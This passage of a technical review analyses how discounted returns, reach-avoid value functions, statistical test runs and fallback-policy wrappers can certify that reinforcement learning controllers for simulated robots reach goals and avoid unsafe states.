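No better bound follows from the expected return and M alone. At γ = 0.99, the policy that always arrives at step 400 has an expected return of 2.76σ. Another policy with the same expected return is inside from step 1 in only 1.2% of runs and arrives one step too late in the rest. A learner can even prefer a worse policy, since one that is inside from step 1 in 2% of runs and never arrives in the rest has an expected return of 3.04σ.

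Knowledge of the system can lower M. If no run can reach the region before step 300, M falls from 152σ to 7.5σ, and the bound for arrival at step 400 rises from 1.2% to 27%.

The exit penalty causes the opposite problem. At γ = 0.99, leaving the region at step 500 lowers the return by about 23,000σ. If a policy always arrives at step 400 but leaves at step 500 in one run in 10,000, its expected return is about 0.46σ. This is below the threshold, so the bound gives no guarantee, even though the policy complies in 99.99% of runs.

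### What a discounted arrival time implies

A simpler reward gives bounds in both directions, though only for arriving and not for staying. Let N be the arrival step, or infinity if the system never arrives, and let D be the average of γ^N. A learner that receives a reward of 1 on first arrival estimates D/γ, so it also has an estimate of D. Now let p be the probability of arriving by step T. Arrivals by then contribute between γ^T and 1 each, and all other runs contribute between 0 and γ^(T+1). It follows that

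(D − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ^(T+1)) ≤ p ≤ D/γ^T.

Neither bound can be improved without further information. The lower bound is exact if the system always arrives at either step 0 or step T + 1, and the upper bound is exact if it arrives at step T or never.

Take a policy that arrives at step 100 in 99% of runs and never in the rest, with a deadline of T = 500:

| γ | D | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
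| 0.99 | 0.362 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 0.896 | 74% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.980 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.99999 | 0.989 | none | 99.4% |

The lower bound is best at a γ of about 0.9993 and falls sharply as γ gets closer to 1. An arrival at step 501 is then worth almost as much as one at step 100, so a large number of runs arriving slightly late would lower D as much as the 1% that never arrive. The upper bound keeps improving as γ approaches 1, because D tends to the probability of ever arriving. An engineer could therefore learn D for several values of γ and use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

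If the system is certain to arrive eventually, the lower bound approaches 1 − (average arrival step)/(T + 1) as γ tends to 1. Markov's inequality gives the same bound.

### A certified bound that fades with time

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a lower bound of this kind into training in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. They look for the minimum-cost policy that has at least a chosen probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe set, with no deadline for reaching it. Their method extends the deterministic reach-avoid values to random systems by averaging over the next state.

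With their signs reversed and the values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the value W of a fixed policy is 1 in the goal and −1 in the unsafe set. Everywhere else it is

W(x) = max{ −g(x), γ × average of W(x′) },

where g is a positive guidance term, such as a distance to the goal. The update is a contraction, so W is unique. The theorem states that wherever W(x) is positive, the policy succeeds from x with probability at least W(x).

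The proof relies on −g(x) being negative, so a positive W outside the goal must equal γ times the average of W over next states. Along a run, only reaching the goal can contribute a positive value, and reaching it at step N contributes γ^N. So W is at most the average of γ^N over all runs, counting failed runs as zero, which is at most the probability of success.

The factor γ^N is also the weakness. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds can be credited with a success probability of at least one half only if it takes at most 68 steps. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 692 steps. Pan and colleagues write that tuning γ alone cannot eliminate this attenuation.

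The same paper qualifies that claim. It considers a simpler value function, with no guidance term and 0 instead of −1 in the unsafe set, and states that some γ below 1 makes the value at least p if the true probability exceeds p. But this γ depends on how late the successes come, which the learner doesn't know, so no γ chosen in advance works for every system.

Because the guided function counts failures as −1, W can remain below the true probability of success even when γ is close to 1. Suppose the system enters the unsafe set at the first step in 10% of runs and reaches the goal at step 100 in the rest. Then W is 0.9γ¹⁰⁰ − 0.1γ, which is 0.23 at γ = 0.99. As γ tends to 1, W rises to 0.8, while the true probability is 0.9.

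Pan and colleagues compensate by dividing W by φ, the average of γ^N over successful runs only. In the example, φ is 0.366 and the corrected estimate is 0.63. They point out that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound. If W and φ were both exact, it would be a lower bound on the probability of success, since W never exceeds φ times that probability. In practice, neural networks estimate both, and an estimate of φ that is half the true value doubles the claimed probability.

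In states where the corrected estimate is at least p, the training algorithm updates the policy to both lower the cost and raise the chance of success, removing the parts of the two updates that conflict. In other states, it updates the policy only to raise the chance of success. The convergence proof covers finite systems and concerns local optima of this surrogate problem, so it does not show that the final policy succeeds with probability p.

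In the experiments p was 0.5 and γ was 0.999 for the new method. On two simulated walking robots with 10% noise in their actions, the policies reached the goal in about 94% of runs for the hopper and 80% for the half-cheetah, with average costs of 43.2 and 42.7. The deterministic method of So, Ge and Fan had costs of 65.2 and 71.5. With the simpler value function, the success rates were only 32% and 44% for the same amount of training, because that function gives no signal until the system first reaches the goal.

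The threshold p worked more as a tuning parameter than as a specification. For the hopper, any p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply but success only slightly. The paper directly compares estimated and true probabilities only for FrozenLake, a small grid game, with the simpler value function. In that comparison, the compensation factor brought the estimates much closer to the true values. For the robots, the measured success rates show that the method trains good policies, but not whether its probability estimates are accurate.

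### Values that equal the probability

A finite deadline makes the correction unnecessary. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) adds the remaining time to the state and freezes the system once it enters the goal or the unsafe set. The only reward is 1 at the final step if the system is in the goal. As with a reward at a fixed step, the expected undiscounted total is exactly the probability of success, which here means reaching the goal in time without first entering the unsafe set.

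When the requirement is to stay in a region, the system freezes only once it is outside, and the value is the probability that it stays inside until time runs out.

With such a value, an error of 0.01 is one percentage point of probability, whether the system arrives at step 50 or step 450. To bound the error of a learned value function, Hoshino and Nakahira use the fact that, in continuous time, the probability satisfies a partial differential equation. Their bound has two terms: the function's mismatch at the boundaries, where the probability is known, and a constant times the amount by which the function violates the equation. The bound applies to the probability that the learned policy achieves, even if that policy is not optimal.

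This requires more than a simulator because the equation contains the system's dynamics and noise. The proof also assumes that noise acts in every direction of the state space. A pendulum with a noisy motor violates this assumption because the noise acts directly on the angular velocity but only indirectly on the angle.

The error bound also depends on the largest violation anywhere, while training measures an average over sampled points. Hoshino and Nakahira relate the two by assuming a limited slope, but in many dimensions a large local error can have little effect on the average. In an eight-dimensional unit cube, a cone-shaped error of height 0.1 and slope 1 raises the average by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

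They tested the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution and on a drifting car with an eight-dimensional state that includes the clock. Training on the differential equation alone could settle on a nearly trivial function that satisfied the equation almost everywhere. Training that started with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually introduced the equation recovered the right solution to the one-dimensional problem. For the car, the learned values agreed with the outcomes of simulated runs.

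### Multiplying values from room to room

Discounted reach-avoid values can be combined across stages of a trip, even under randomness. If a system crosses one room in i steps and the next in j steps, the discount factor for the whole trip is the product of the two rooms' factors, γ^(i+j). Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) use this property to plan in large buildings in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They train a separate policy for leaving a room through each door while avoiding moving adversaries. A planner then works on a small graph that uses the discounted value of crossing a room in place of a transition probability. They prove that a plan has the same value on this graph as in the full system, provided the graph uses the true value of each room for each entrance.

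Discounting still distorts the choice of route. Suppose every room takes 20 steps and γ = 0.99, so discounting reduces a route's value by 18% per room, as much as an 18% chance of failure would. A route through five rooms with a 95% chance of success in each has a 77% chance of success overall, and a route through two rooms with a 70% chance in each has a 49% chance. Their discounted values are 0.28 and 0.33, so the planner takes the riskier route.

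The true room values are unknown, so Delgrange and colleagues compute them from a simplified model that they learn along with the policies. Their guarantee says that the discounted values in the model and in the real system differ by at most

L × (average episode length)/(1 − γ),

where L measures how far the model's transitions are from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate L from simulation with a known confidence. For the full building, L combines the errors of the rooms, weighted by how differently the planner enters them than training did.

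The reported bounds on L for single rooms are between 0.48 and 0.78. With γ = 0.99, the permitted difference is at least 48 even for one-step episodes, although the values lie between 0 and 1. For 100-step episodes, L would have to be about 10⁻⁵ to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1.

In a building of nine rooms, with three lives, the controller reached its target in 70% of test runs. The model predicted a discounted value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01. Delgrange and colleagues describe the predicted and observed values as close, but here they differ by a factor of 43. If all successful runs took equally long, the measured value would correspond to about 420 steps per run. The experiment does show that splitting the task helps learning, since a single network trained on the whole building did not learn to reach the target, even with a shaped reward.

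### How much error the threshold tolerates

Estimation error matters even when nothing is random. Theorem III.17 of De Lellis and colleagues tolerates only errors smaller than the distance between the true return and σ. Without a base reward and with the largest bonus, that distance is

σ (γ^(n−1−k_s) − 1)

for a system that arrives at step n and stays. For k_s = 500:

| Arrival step | Distance at γ = 0.99 | Share of M | Distance at γ = 0.999 | Share of M |
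|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55σ | 36% | 0.49σ | 30% |
| 400 | 1.76σ | 1.2% | 0.11σ | 6.4% |
| 500 | 0.010σ | 0.007% | 0.0010σ | 0.06% |

For an arrival exactly at the deadline, the error must be below about 1% of σ at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. Measuring errors against σ makes the larger discount factor look misleadingly bad, because a network's errors tend to grow with the range of values it has to fit, and the largest return is 152σ at γ = 0.99 but only 1.65σ at 0.999. As a share of M, the tolerance for late arrivals is greater at 0.999. The exit penalty of 3.5 million σ at γ = 0.99 widens the range much further.

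An engineer who knows that no error exceeds ε can ensure that the true return is above σ by requiring a learned value above σ + ε. But a policy is sure to pass this test only if its true return exceeds σ + 2ε. If ε is 1% of M, the latest arrival that is sure to pass is step 361 at γ = 0.99 and step 468 at γ = 0.999.

Finding ε is difficult. One can measure how far the learned values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. If this mismatch is at most e for every state and action, the error of a value is at most e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ). For this bound to guarantee an error below 1% of σ at γ = 0.99, e must be below 0.0001σ. For an error below 0.1% of σ at γ = 0.999, e must be below 0.000001σ. These limits apply to every action in every state, including states that training rarely visited.

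Estimation errors also tend to produce false certificates, because the test uses the largest estimated action value. Suppose the 26 torques in the pendulum table all have the same true value, just below σ, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The largest estimate is then about two standard deviations too high on average. Double DQN reduces this bias but doesn't guarantee a bound on it.

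In a random system, randomness and estimation error both lower the guaranteed probability of compliance. If the estimate Ĵ_avg can differ from the true J_avg by up to ε, the guaranteed probability drops to (Ĵ_avg − ε − σ)/(M − σ).

### Counting compliant runs

A tester who can run the finished policy can count compliant runs instead of using the return. Establishing 99% compliance at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure (rounded to 300 earlier), because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299. Establishing 99.9% compliance at the same confidence takes 2,995 such runs.

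The test can allow failures if the tester sets the maximum number beforehand. Allowing one failure requires 473 runs, and allowing two requires 628.

For both example policies, test runs can support a much stronger guarantee than the return bound. If a policy always arrives at step 400, the bound at γ = 0.99 can't guarantee a success probability above 1.2%, however precisely the learner knows the expected return, while 299 test runs support a lower bound of 99%. For the policy that drops out once in 10,000 runs, the return bound guarantees nothing, but the policy has a 97% chance of passing the 299-run test.

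Counting is valid only if the runs are independent, the starting states are drawn as they will be in use, and the policy does not change afterwards. Testing many versions of a policy also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If an engineer tests 20 versions during training, each with a true compliance of 99%, and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Choosing among five policies while keeping 95% confidence in the choice requires 459 runs per policy instead of 299.

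A reasonable division of labour is to let the learned values guide training and let the count decide whether to deploy.

### Handing control to a fallback policy

A wrapper can instead supervise the learned policy while it runs. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* describes one called CALF-Wrapper. It assumes that the engineer already has a fallback policy that provably reaches the goal set and keeps the system there, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. The learned policy is there to improve performance. At each step, the wrapper uses the learned policy's value estimate and a random number to choose between the two policies' actions.

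CALF-Wrapper is named after an earlier algorithm, CALF ("Critic as a Lyapunov Function"). A critic is a learned value function, and a Lyapunov function is a quantity that must keep falling as a system approaches its target. CALF kept learning during operation and solved a constrained optimisation problem at every step. CALF-Wrapper leaves both policies and the critic unchanged, and its decision takes one evaluation of the critic and a few comparisons.

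By the main theorem, the wrapped system inherits the fallback's goal-reaching property. Unlike the guarantee from a return threshold, this result doesn't depend on the critic being accurate. For example, a simple rule could let the learned policy act only when the critic's value is at least 1 higher than when the policy last acted. A bounded value can rise by 1 only finitely many times, so the fallback eventually has control permanently, even if the critic is wrong everywhere.

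Such an argument gives no useful deadline by itself. With the pendulum's standard reward and γ = 0.99, values range from −1627 to 0, so the simple rule could allow more than 1,600 learned actions, though the whole task lasts only 1,000 steps. Bounding the settling time requires a further assumption about how fast the fallback approaches the goal. The weaker version of this assumption bounds the expected distance from the goal set over time, and the stronger one bounds the distance itself with probability 1. Under either, the paper derives probability bounds on when the wrapped system enters a neighbourhood of the goal set and stays there.

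Guaranteeing that the distance stays small can take many more steps than guaranteeing that it is small at a single step. Suppose the expected distance at step t is at most 3 × 0.99^t. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the distance exceeds 0.42 at step 500 is at most 4.7%. Summing the same bound over every step from t onwards bounds the chance that the distance exceeds 0.42 at any of them, and this sum falls below 5% only when t reaches 952.

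The experiments used four simulated control tasks and policies learned with two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3. With the wrapper, the policies reached the goal in every test run and performed well on the task. The comparison included versions of PPO and TD3 trained with a limit on the failure rate. These versions score each failed run as 1 and each successful run as 0, so the expected score is the failure probability, but training may not satisfy the limit. Success in every test run still leaves statistical uncertainty about the true success rate, and the theoretical guarantee is no stronger than what has been proved about the fallback.

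The wrapper does not keep the system out of unsafe states on the way. The paper describes several methods that do, including Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy when the estimated discounted probability of a future violation exceeds a threshold. Discounting understates probabilities, which is cautious when estimating success but dangerous when estimating failure, because a distant failure looks unlikely even if it is certain. At γ = 0.99, a certain violation 300 steps ahead has a discounted probability of 5%. With a threshold of 30%, the recovery policy would not take over until 119 steps before the violation, which may not leave it enough time.
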